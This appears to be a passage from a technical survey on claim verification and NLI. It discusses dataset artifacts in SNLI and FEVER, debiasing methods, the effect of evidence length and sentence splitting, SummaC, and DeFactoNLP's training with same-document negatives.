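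Fact-checking often depends on nationalities, countries and the order of events, so a model with these gaps would miss refutations. Pretraining may have filled many of them since then, as Chen and colleagues' SNLI-trained T5 missed few of the real contradictions in RefNLI.

### How a cue misfires on a retrieved sentence

Suppose a pipeline has to check the claim "Aristotle had no students" and retrieves the sentence "Aristotle was born in Stagira, in northern Greece". The sentence contains nothing about students, so the right label is NEI.

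In the decomposable attention model, "Aristotle" in the claim matches "Aristotle" in the sentence. In SNLI, a matching subject usually means the same person in the same photo. The words "no" and "students" have no real counterpart in the sentence, but the attention weights must still add up to one, so the model compares "no" with a mixture of "born", "northern" and the other words. In training, an unmatched "no" usually came with a contradiction, so this comparison probably raises the contradiction score. The model then sums the comparisons, and the sum may not clearly show that the sentence is about something else.

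Among the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues examined, 84% of those containing the word "no" were contradictions. With balanced classes, the word raises the odds of a contradiction from 1:2 to 84:16, a factor of 10.5. If the rest of the pair gave contradiction a probability of 20%, the odds would rise from 0.25 to about 2.6, and the probability to 72%. This rough calculation assumes that the model treats the cue as independent of the rest of the pair, which a neural network needn't do.

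The cue also doesn't help a model choose between retrieved sentences. It is in the claim, so it raises the contradiction score by the same factor whether the retrieved sentence is about Aristotle's birthplace or his pupils. Training on SNLI never penalises this, because workers wrote each hypothesis for one particular premise.

Other cues, such as the words "sleeping", "outdoors" and "cat", are rare in claims about films and politicians, so a model that depended on them would lose their help but not be misled by them. The word-overlap shortcut should make a model wrongly predict support, yet the same T5 model's errors on uninformative sentences were mostly false contradictions. A retrieved sentence usually shares only some of the claim's words, so this shortcut rarely applies fully.

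### FEVER's own cues

If artifacts make SNLI bad training data for claim verification, data from the target domain, such as FEVER, should have the same problem, because people wrote FEVER's claims too. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy on the three labels, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

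Much of this seems to come from how annotators altered true claims to make false ones. In the training set, refuted claims contain 83% of the occurrences of "did not", 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to". The interface's warning about "not" may have led annotators to use other negative phrases. General knowledge also makes some claims easy to judge, but it probably isn't the main reason, because a simpler network scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no knowledge of the world.

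Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, came to the milder conclusion that FEVER is fairly free of superficial artifacts. They found that "not" predicts a refuted claim 86% of the time but appears in only 4% of claims. But they measured short patterns one at a time, and a classifier can combine many weak cues. Even "to" is slightly informative, since 53% of the claims that contain it are refuted.

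These cues complicate the original comparison between SNLI and FEVER as training data. A model that reads no evidence scores 23 points higher on FEVER than the SNLI-trained model did with the evidence. Up to about half of the 42-point gap between the SNLI model and its closest FEVER-trained counterpart could therefore come from learning how FEVER's claims are worded. Negation signals refutation in FEVER and contradiction in SNLI, so this cue should have helped the SNLI model on FEVER and can't explain its poor performance.

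Schuster and colleagues then built a test that can't be solved from the claim alone. They started with 239 pairs of claims and evidence and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but the opposite facts. For example, FEVER pairs the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network with evidence that it is a Spanish-language one. The new pair swaps the two languages, so the evidence still refutes the claim. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so guessing from the claim alone gets exactly 50%.

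| Model trained on FEVER | FEVER pairs | Rebalanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN (from the winning 2018 system) | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Some of the new evidence is false, and BERT's predictions may have been less responsive to it because BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia. But ESIM had no such pretraining and did slightly worse, so this can't be the whole explanation. Much of the FEVER-trained models' accuracy evidently came from patterns in the claims, and a good score on FEVER doesn't mean that a model will verify other claims well.

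Evidence can contain cues as well. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines the shortcuts models can learn from how researchers choose evidence for "not enough information" (NEI) claims. These shortcuts matter for any method that builds its own uninformative pairs.

### Attempts to remove the cues

Another option is to change the training instead of the data. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to claims whose label went against their cues, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy on the rebalanced pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered it on ordinary FEVER pairs from 86.2% to 84.6%. A stronger method, product of experts, trains the main model together with a claim-only model and multiplies their probabilities, so the main model gains little from learning the same cues. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*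 (2019), this improved BERT's accuracy on the rebalanced pairs by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports the resulting accuracy as 66.25%, still far below the 84.46% on ordinary pairs.

Another approach, delexicalization, replaces specific words with general categories. In *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) noticed that 31 of 34 statements with the phrase "American Author" had the same label. They replaced names, dates and numbers with tags, so that "Singapore Airlines" became "organization-c1" in both the claim and the evidence. The shared number shows that both texts mention the same organisation without revealing which one. Another version also replaced ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories such as "motion".

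They trained a decomposable attention model on FEVER and tested it on the Fake News Challenge (FNC), which pairs headlines with news articles. They also trained it on FNC and tested it on FEVER. Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021) later tried the idea with BERT in *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*.

| Model and training text | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER |
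|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, original text | 48.86% | about 41% |
| Names deleted | 40.23% | 33.33% |
| Names replaced, matches not marked | 46.27% | 35.72% |
| Names replaced, matches marked | 53.59% | 46.47% |
| Names and other content words replaced, matches marked | 46.71% | 51.77% |
| BERT, original text | 68.93% | 73.21% |
| BERT, names replaced, matches marked | 54.27% | 62.99% |
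| BERT, same text, guided by a second model | 73.14% | 74.58% |

For the older model, replacing names helped in both directions only when the tags showed which names matched. Knowing whether two texts mentioned the same thing was evidently more useful than knowing its category. Masking alone seriously hurt BERT's performance, probably because it hid names that BERT had already learned something about. Mithun and colleagues got a small improvement by training the model on masked text to imitate one trained on the original text. None of these experiments started from SNLI, whose captions contain so few names that masking them would change little.

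Counterfactual editing deals with SNLI's cues more directly. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), workers changed a premise or hypothesis as little as possible to change the pair's label. The same hypothesis could then appear with two labels, depending on its premise. A hypothesis-only network trained on the original and edited pairs together had 44% accuracy on SNLI's test set, compared with 69% for the same kind of network trained on SNLI.

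In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on counterfactually edited pairs helps with unfamiliar text. They trained RoBERTa on either 8,300 pairs from the edited dataset, including the originals, or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested it on MultiNLI. The edited data gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, as any larger sample would, but no advantage over the same number of ordinary pairs. This is likely in part because the edited set was less varied, with only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

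Training on the edited pairs made the model rely more on one shortcut, negation. Huang and colleagues tested the models by adding "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. The model trained on edited pairs did worse than either of the others. They suspect that workers had often used negation to turn other pairs into contradictions, which would have strengthened the association between negation and contradiction that the editing was meant to weaken.

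This is evidence against artifacts as the main cause of poor transfer, since greatly weakening the cues in the hypotheses didn't improve it. It isn't decisive, though. MultiNLI's workers followed nearly the same instructions as SNLI's, so a model that has learned SNLI's cues may still benefit from them on MultiNLI. Huang and colleagues also didn't test on claims and retrieved evidence. Still, artifacts explain the high SNLI scores better than they explain the same models' poor results on claims. The false contradictions on unrelated sentences fit the shared-scene assumption more closely than any list of cue words.

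### Cues in data written by language models

Replacing crowdworkers with a language model can make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B and had each write new hypotheses for about a third of the training premises. When they trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's.

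The language models' text was far more repetitive than what people had written. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and "swimming" appears in about a third of its contradictions. A simple classifier using only ten words could correctly label over 60% of each of the three model-written datasets, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Checking the labels wouldn't have revealed this problem, because every pair can be labeled correctly even when the hypotheses alone predict the labels. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, so the two datasets share cues. The generating models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered, so these figures show what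 can happen without precautions rather than what a careful developer would get today.

Machine-written claims don't always have stronger cues than human-written ones. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compared SciFact's expert-written claims with claims that a language model generated from scientific text and an automatic procedure then negated. On SciFact's development set, a claim-only model scored well above chance when trained on the expert-written claims but close to chance when trained on the generated ones. The generated claims may contain fewer cues, or different ones that don't work on SciFact.

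## Evidence longer than one sentence

Training on SNLI exposes a model only to single-sentence premises, but real evidence is often much longer. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports that SNLI's premises average 14 words, while the news articles in one fact-checking dataset average 546. FEVER's evidence is closer in length to SNLI's premises. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports averages of 17 tokens for SNLI's premises, 48 for FEVER's evidence and about 2,400 for a collection of contracts, using the language model T5's tokenizer. These differences are another reason to doubt Premise 3.

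A system can give the model all the evidence at once, or it can split the evidence into sentences, score each one against the claim, and combine the scores (aggregation).

### Choosing between summaries

Much of what is known about the effect of evidence length comes from checking machine-written summaries. A summary is correct if the source document entails everything in it, so each summary sentence serves as a claim and the document serves as the evidence. Unlike claim verification, this task has only two labels, because a summary sentence is wrong whether the document contradicts it or just doesn't mention it.

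Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, had crowdworkers check news summaries from three systems and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. One article reported that a duchess was about to give birth and make Prince George an older brother, and the summary had the prince giving birth. Falke and colleagues then tried using NLI models to choose the most correct of several summaries of the same article. They scored a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ as

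σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max over d of N(d, sⱼ),

where N(d, sⱼ) is the model's probability that document sentence d entails sⱼ. One supporting sentence is enough for each summary sentence, so the formula takes the maximum over the document. Every summary sentence needs support, so it averages over the summary.

They tested this on 107 articles, each with five summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect. In a second test, the model received one source sentence and had to pick a correct summary sentence over an incorrect one.

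| NLI model and training data | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None (summariser's own ranking) | 42.1% | – |
| Random choice | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention, SNLI | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| ESIM, SNLI | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder, MultiNLI | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| InferSent, MultiNLI | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 28.0% | 35.9% |
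| People | – | 16.1% |

Reranking with decomposable attention was no better than choosing at random, and it put more incorrect summaries first than the summariser had. ESIM helped slightly in the same test, but on 100 new articles it raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 11 articles and did the reverse for 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

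The second test tells us more about the effect of length, because it leaves nothing to search for or combine. The models still chose the wrong sentence about twice as often as people did, or more, so much of the failure had nothing to do with long documents. In one example, the source sentence said that a home built for a former prime minister had been opened for inspection. All five models gave at least a 96% probability that it entailed "the home was built for inspection", probably because the words match.

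### Scoring every pair of sentences

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models could check single summary sentences against whole articles. It reported balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on correct and on incorrect sentences, so guessing gives 50%. BERT scored 51.5% when trained on MultiNLI and 52.1% when trained on FEVER, a claim verification dataset, so training on claim verification evidently didn't help with whole articles either. The often-repeated figure of 52% for off-the-shelf NLI models comes from these results.

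Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, blamed a mismatch between the single sentences in NLI training data and the documents in such tests. Their method, SummaC, has three steps:

1. Split the document and the summary into sentences.
2. Use an NLI model to calculate the probability that each document sentence entails each summary sentence.
3. Take the highest probability for each summary sentence, then average these maxima.

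For a document with four sentences and a summary with three, they give these scores:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

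The average of the maxima is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67, and the low third score shows which sentence lacks support. When the same kind of model was given the whole document and summary at once, it assigned a 91% probability to entailment despite the error. But one invented sentence among nine well-supported ones would barely lower the average.

A maximum also depends on a single score, which may be wrong. A second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses all the scores in a column. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges and applies learned weights to the counts. With five ranges, the first column above would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. Laban and colleagues trained these weights on 10,000 automatically generated examples.

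| Method | Kryściński and colleagues' test set | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MultiNLI, whole article | 51.5% | – |
| BERT trained on FEVER, whole article | 52.1% | – |
| RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, whole article | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| SummaC, maximum and average | 83.8% | 72.1% |
| SummaC-Conv | 89.5% | 74.4% |

On the same test set, then, the improvement over the original 52% is more than 30 points. But splitting isn't the only change, because SummaC also used a larger model than BERT's original test and added VitaminC to its training data. VitaminC contains claims paired with slightly different versions of the same evidence, some supporting the claim and some refuting it. Laban and colleagues' own comparison separates the two changes:

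| Training data | Whole document and summary | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 56.4% | 70.3% |
| MultiNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 72.1% |

Splitting the documents added 14 points for the model trained on MultiNLI and nothing for the model also trained on VitaminC. VitaminC's evidence averages only 43 tokens, so the second model can't have learned to handle long documents from training on them. Better training on short pairs helped as much as splitting did, which suggests that long documents mostly exposed weaknesses the first model already had.

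Mismatched length also doesn't explain the earlier reranking results. Falke and colleagues had already split their documents and used the same maximum and average. The difference lay in the NLI models. SummaC scored 56.9% when Laban and colleagues ran it with an SNLI-trained decomposable attention model. With newer models trained on SNLI, it reached 66.6%, still below the 70.9% it reached with a large model trained on MultiNLI. Even with all the evidence cut to the length of a caption, SNLI remained the worst training data they tried.

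This comparison also understates the weakness of SNLI models, because SummaC normally uses only the entailment probability, and these models' worst fault on retrieved text is predicting false contradictions. A claim verifier has to recognise refutations, so it can't ignore contradiction predictions.

### Finding the relevant sentences

NLI scores can also be used to select evidence. Schuster and colleagues trained T5 on a mix of SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC, then used it to find the relevant sentences in contracts of about 80 sentences. They ranked sentences by how strongly the model scored them as supporting or contradicting the claim. They expected this to work better than ranking by similarity, because a sentence can closely resemble a claim without bearing on its truth.

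In 61% of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence. When Schuster and colleagues set the cutoff low enough to find 80% of the marked sentences, 41% of the selected sentences were correct, compared with 31% for the best similarity method and 6% for TF-IDF.

When the single strongest score decided the verdict, the average of the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction was 0.415. It rose to 0.528 when the model processed the five most supporting and five most contradicting sentences together and produced a new verdict, since it could then compare them.

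Newer results are less favourable to ranking by NLI scores. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ranked the evidence for 1,000 claims from three datasets, including FEVER. A ranking scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of sentences, beyond the minimum needed, that a reader going down the list must read to reach sufficient evidence. The best possible score is therefore 1. The table gives the average score by the number of sentences a verdict requires.

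| Ranking method | One sentence | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, choosing one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

One of their claims is that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. The band is Forevermore according to one sentence, and Forevermore formed in Indianapolis according to another. These sentences refute the claim only when combined. An NLI model that judges them separately can correctly label both neutral and so rank them no higher than irrelevant text. Similarity scores at least reflect that one mentions the album and the other a band's origins. GPT-4o did better partly because its choice of each sentence could depend on those it had already chosen.

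### Real claims and false alarms

FEVER's annotators wrote short claims about single facts, but sentences in real articles often contain several. To build the *WiCE* dataset, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) took sentences from Wikipedia as claims and the web articles they cite as evidence, with about 120 sentences of evidence per claim. They used GPT-3.5 to split each claim into individual facts, called subclaims, with an average of three per claim. Crowdworkers found that the subclaims covered everything in the claim 92.3% of the time, and that 97.7% of subclaims were faithful to it.

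Splitting the claims into subclaims makes the labels more informative. In the development set, the cited articles fully supported 33% of claims but 56% of subclaims. More than half of the claims were partly supported and would be labeled neutral in a typical NLI dataset.

Kamoi and colleagues tested NLI models on whether the evidence fully supports each claim. They compared evidence split into single sentences with evidence split into chunks of up to 256 tokens, using the highest entailment score from any sentence or chunk.

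| Model and training data | Unit of evidence | F1 on claims | Accuracy on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | – | 49.6 | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | Sentence | 47.3 | 31.0% |
| T5-3B, ANLI | Sentence | 48.0 | 41.9% |
| T5-3B, ANLI | Chunk | 64.3 | 75.1% |
| T5-3B, ANLI and WiCE | Chunk | 72.1 | 79.1% |
| People | – | 83.3 | 92.0% |

The SNLI model's F1 and accuracy imply that it labeled almost every claim as supported, including nearly all of the two-thirds that weren't supported. It did somewhat better on subclaims, where its accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 55.8% for always answering "supported".

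Taking the maximum over many sentences makes this kind of error likely. If a model mislabels a fraction e of uninformative sentences as support, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error among n uninformative sentences is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per sentence | 5 sentences | 30 sentences | 120 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 99.8% |

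FEVER's original pipeline passes five sentences to the inference model, a news article has about 30, and the evidence for a WiCE claim has 120. A model that is 99% reliable on single sentences can therefore be unreliable on a document, because each sentence is another chance for an error. Errors within one document probably aren't independent, so the chance of at least one should be lower than if they were, but it still grows with the number of sentences. The chance of a false contradiction grows in the same way.

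Using chunks instead of sentences reduces the number of chances for error from about 120 to about seven and keeps neighbouring sentences together. For the T5 model trained on ANLI, the scores imply that this switch raised the share of unsupported claims it recognised from about 23% to 79%. The share of supported claims it recognised fell from about 81% to 68%. One would expect this if many of the errors were false alarms, though the extra context may have helped too.

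Splitting a claim into subclaims can help even when the evidence stays the same. Kamoi and colleagues scored each subclaim and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. This method raised the AUROC of a T5-Large model trained on ANLI from 79.2% to 83.3% on WiCE, and from 80.2% to 87.2% on the longest claims in VitaminC. A larger model gained less, and on one dataset of paraphrases it did slightly worse.

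### What a sentence loses on its own

Splitting evidence also separates sentences from the text that explains them. In Chen and colleagues' example about Sabbir Khan, the page title would show who "he" is. Adding 128 tokens of surrounding text raised a WiCE-trained model's F1 at finding evidence for claims from 49.0 to 67.4. A model trained on ANLI before WiCE improved only from 62.0 to 64.8.

Splitting evidence into sentences lowers accuracy most on dialogue, because one speaker's words often make sense only as a reply to another's. Mishra and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into NLI pairs and tested a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. On questions about dialogues, its accuracy was 67.8% with the whole text and 42.3% when they split the text into sentences. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

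Breaking text into still smaller pieces has a similar drawback. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), reducing text to a set of elementary facts lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI but by 14 on ANLI. ANLI's passages are longer than SNLI's captions, but people also wrote its hypotheses to depend on details that models miss, so length isn't the only difference between the datasets.

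A common compromise is to retrieve the sentences most similar to a claim and check the claim against each one together with its neighbours. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested this with six automatic checkers, including SummaC, on stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. Most did better with more neighbouring text, but they were less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the document, for which no single passage holds the evidence.

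### How much of the gap is due to length

The need to combine sentences can explain only part of the SNLI model's failure on FEVER. Thorne and colleagues supplied the gold evidence, and only 16.82% of claims need more than one sentence. Even if the SNLI model got all of these claims wrong and the FEVER-trained model got them all right, this would account for only about 17 of the 42 points between them. The evidence sentences for the other claims are longer than captions, but their length seems unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. Schuster and colleagues found that their model did well on short hypotheses even when the premise was much longer than those in its training data. Its performance fell sharply only near its input limit of 512 tokens, where the software began cutting off text. For premises over that limit, splitting the text raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.41.

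The length of the evidence matters more when it is a whole document. A model that Mishra and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 51.9% on Kryściński and colleagues' test set when given whole articles and 69.9% when given them one sentence at a time. The same kind of model did better still when trained on pairs made from reading-comprehension questions, which have longer premises.

| Source of training pairs | Average premise | Balanced accuracy, whole article |
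|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 22 words | 51.9% |
| CosmosQA | 75 words | 56.0% |
| DREAM | 110 words | 75.7% |
| MultiRC | 252 words | 82.0% |
| RACE | 271 words | 86.6% |

Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that premise length is the main obstacle. The pattern is striking, but the datasets also differ in size, subject and the reasoning they require, and RACE is by far the largest of the four reading-comprehension sets. A fairer test would be to train models on the same questions with the passages cut to the relevant sentences. Mishra and colleagues also show that the MultiNLI model's accuracy falls as passages get longer while the RACE model's holds up, but the RACE model has an advantage in that comparison because some of the passages come from RACE.

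Evidence length is also only part of the reason models still trail people on WiCE. When Kamoi and colleagues gave their best model the right evidence sentences, its F1 rose to 78.0, against 83.3 for people, so finding the evidence accounts for about half of the gap that remained after training. The claims are also harder than FEVER's. Of those they examined, 68% required some inference beyond paraphrase, compared with 24% in FEVER. Part of this difficulty comes from their filtering, which removed claims that another NLI model judged fully supported.

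Large language models can read whole documents without splitting them, but length still affects their accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B lost accuracy when the researchers inserted only blank space between the evidence and the question. Both models are small and old by current standards. *WildTrace* (2026) tested much stronger models on questions whose evidence is scattered through long documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 75.3 out of 100, and the leading models' scores declined gradually as the documents grew.

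## Retraining on pairs with negatives from the same document

SNLI contains nothing like the sentences that surround the evidence on an encyclopedia page. FEVER draws on such pages but supplies no evidence for its NEI claims, so retraining an SNLI model on FEVER first requires making uninformative pairs. In *DeFactoNLP*, Reddy, Rocha and Esteves (2018) made them by pairing each claim with another sentence from the document that contained its evidence.

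DeFactoNLP, an entry in the 2018 FEVER competition, judged evidence with a version of the decomposable attention model that scored 86.4% on SNLI's test set. The team noticed that this model did badly on FEVER claims and candidate evidence, so they decided to retrain it.

### The procedure

1. Train the model on SNLI.
2. Take every FEVER claim that annotators labelled supported or refuted, and pair it with each piece of evidence they marked for it. Label the pair "entailment" if the claim is supported and "contradiction" if it is refuted. If a piece of evidence has several sentences, keep only the first.
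3. For each of these pairs, draw a random sentence from the same document, make sure that it isn't part of any evidence for the claim, and add it to the data as a "neutral" pair with the same claim.
4. Discard random pairs from the larger classes to balance the data.
5. Continue training the model on the pairs that remain.

The guidelines for FEVER's annotators include the claim "David Schwimmer finished acting in Friends in 2005". A sentence about the roles Schwimmer took after the series ended in 2004 is the evidence against it. Step 2 turns the claim and this sentence into a contradiction pair. Step 3 pairs the claim with another sentence from the same page, perhaps one about Schwimmer's childhood, and labels the pair neutral. If step 4 keeps both pairs, the model has to learn different labels for the same claim. It can't tell the pairs apart by checking whether the sentence is about Schwimmer,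 so it has to use the information about him in each sentence.

People wrote the claim, marked the evidence and reached the verdict. Only the neutral pairing is synthetic, because a program chose the sentence and nobody checked the label.

A model can't tell from a claim's wording whether a pair is neutral, because nearly every claim appears in both neutral and non-neutral pairs. But the wording can still help it tell entailment from contradiction. Schulte and colleagues found that "not" is a strong cue for refutation in FEVER, and no claim in the new data appears with both verdicts. Once the model has recognised a sentence as informative, it can often guess the verdict from the claim alone.

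The procedure produced 122,892 entailment pairs, 48,825 contradiction pairs and 147,588 neutral pairs for training. The neutral pairs fall about 24,000 short of one for each entailment or contradiction pair, possibly because some pages are too short to supply another sentence. If step 4 cut every class to the size of the smallest, it left about 146,000 pairs, less than half of the total. The procedure did not use FEVER's own 35,639 NEI training claims.

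### Scores before and after retraining

Reddy and colleagues tested the model on pairs that they had made in the same way from other FEVER claims.

| F1 | SNLI only | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Contradiction | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.45** | **0.70** |

The low scores before retraining are consistent with FEVER's original experiment, in which a similar SNLI model had an accuracy of 38.54%. The F1 score for neutral improved most and accounts for just over half of the gain in macro-F1. About 47% of the test pairs are neutral. If Reddy and colleagues kept those proportions, guessing labels at random would give an F1 of 0.39 on neutral, so the SNLI model was no better than chance at recognising uninformative sentences from the right page.

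It is harder to tell what caused the improvement, because retraining introduced encyclopedia text, FEVER's style of claim, FEVER's standard of refutation and same-document negatives all at once. Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain with another kind of negative, which would have shown how much the choice of negatives mattered. They also didn't train a model on the new pairs without SNLI, so the benefit of starting from SNLI is unknown.

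The scores for each label don't separate these causes either, because better recognition of neutral pairs also raises F1 on the other labels. Suppose a model finds 70% of the contradictions in this test set and mislabels 10% of the entailments and 40% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. Its F1 on contradiction is 0.56. If training cuts the 40% to 10% and changes nothing else, F1 rises to 0.71, even though the model finds no more contradictions than before. The actual rise from 0.44 to 0.64 could have happened in much the same way.

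The test also favours the retrained model because the test pairs come from the same procedure as the training pairs and share any regularities it created. One likely regularity is that a marked evidence sentence shares more words with the claim than a random sentence from the same page. In the Schwimmer example, the evidence mentions *Friends* and the sentence about childhood probably doesn't. A model could do well on such pairs by checking whether the sentence mentions the rest of the claim as well as its subject. It would then fail on a sentence about Schwimmer's role in *Friends* that gives no dates, and a search based on shared words tends to find such sentences.

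### The full system

In the competition, DeFactoNLP gave the retrained model one sentence at a time. The sentences included every sentence on the pages whose titles best matched the names in the claim, and the five that the FEVER baseline's retrieval would have selected. Much of what the model classified was therefore ordinary text from the right page, like the text in its neutral training pairs.

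A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, then turned the separate judgments into a verdict. For each label, it used the number of sentences the model had given that label and the label's total, average and highest probability. Reddy and colleagues trained it on 10,000 claims, 4,000 of them NEI. If the verdict was supported or refuted, the system returned up to five of the sentences that most strongly favoured it. The results below come from Thorne and colleagues' competition report, which lists DeFactoNLP under the team name Directed Acyclic Graph.

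| | FEVER baseline | DeFactoNLP | Winning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 48.84% | 51.36% | 68.21% |
| FEVER score | 27.45% | 38.33% | 64.21% |
| Precision of evidence | 11.28% | 51.91% | 42.27% |
| Recall of evidence | 47.87% | 36.36% | 70.91% |

DeFactoNLP's label accuracy was only 2.5 points above the baseline, although macro-F1 had risen by 0.25 on the retraining test. The system came 12th of 24 entries by FEVER score. Poor retrieval was partly responsible, and a model that reads one sentence at a time can't judge claims that need evidence from several.

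The precision of the evidence is more encouraging. The baseline returned all the sentences it retrieved, whereas DeFactoNLP returned only those that its model classified as informative, and over half of them were marked as evidence. This suggests that the retrained model was useful as a filter. But the two systems also retrieved different sentences, and Reddy and colleagues don't report results for the full system with the SNLI-only model.

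The error analysis shows that the original problem persisted. For the claim "Tilda Swinton is a vegan", which annotators labelled NEI, the system found many sentences about Swinton but none about diet. For claims like this, the model still labelled some sentences as supporting or refuting. These should have been easy cases, because the sentences don't mention the disputed fact and closely resemble the same-document negatives in the training data. Reading a whole page also gives the model many chances to make an error. The random forest can learn to discount a single supporting or refuting label among many neutral ones, but it evidently didn't always do so.

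Other errors came from using sentences from the wrong page. For a claim about the film *Soul Food*, the system used sentences from the page on its soundtrack. Same-document negatives can't teach a model to reject such evidence, because they always come from a page with real evidence for the claim. The model would need to train on sentences from the wrong page, like those in RefNLI.

### Random and nearest-page negatives

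Developers also can't make same-document negatives for a claim like the one about Swinton, since no document holds evidence for or against it. To train on FEVER's NEI claims, they must find a sentence some other way. Thorne and colleagues compared two methods for their baseline. One drew a sentence at random from all of Wikipedia, which for Swinton might be about a river in Peru. The other drew a sentence from the page their retrieval system ranked as most similar to the claim, which might well be Swinton's own page.

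The nearest page is sometimes the wrong one, so negatives drawn from it are probably a mixture of sentences about the claim's subject and sentences about something similar. The top-ranked page held a full set of evidence for only 25.31% of supported and refuted development claims, although claims that need several pages count as failures in this figure.

The table gives the accuracy of the decomposable attention model on the development set after training with each kind of negative.

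| Test | Random sentences | Nearest page |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence sentences | 88.00% | 80.82% |
| Whole gold pages | 69.05% | 63.68% |
| Pipeline, label only | 50.37% | 52.09% |
| Pipeline, correct evidence required | 23.53% | 32.57% |

Random negatives look better in the first row because they made the test easier as well as the training. The test's NEI claims also had no gold evidence, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply sentences for them, apparently by the same method as in training. A model can identify a random sentence as uninformative just by detecting that it is about a different subject. If the model trained on random sentences labelled every NEI claim correctly, it labelled about 82% of the other claims correctly.

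In the pipeline, the text for an NEI claim comes from retrieval, which looks for sentences that resemble the claim. This mostly removes the difference in subject that the model had relied on, and Thorne and colleagues found that it lowered the model's recall on NEI claims. Training on nearest-page negatives had prepared the other model for at least some of the related sentences that retrieval returns.

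The advantage of nearest-page negatives was 1.7 points for the label but 9.0 points when the system also had to return correct evidence. On supported and refuted claims, a model that gives verdicts too freely often picks the right one even when retrieval has missed the evidence, and it receives no credit for this under the second measure. The difference between the last two rows, which measures how often this happened, is 26.8 points for the model trained on random sentences (more than half of its correct labels) and 19.5 points for the model trained on nearest-page sentences.

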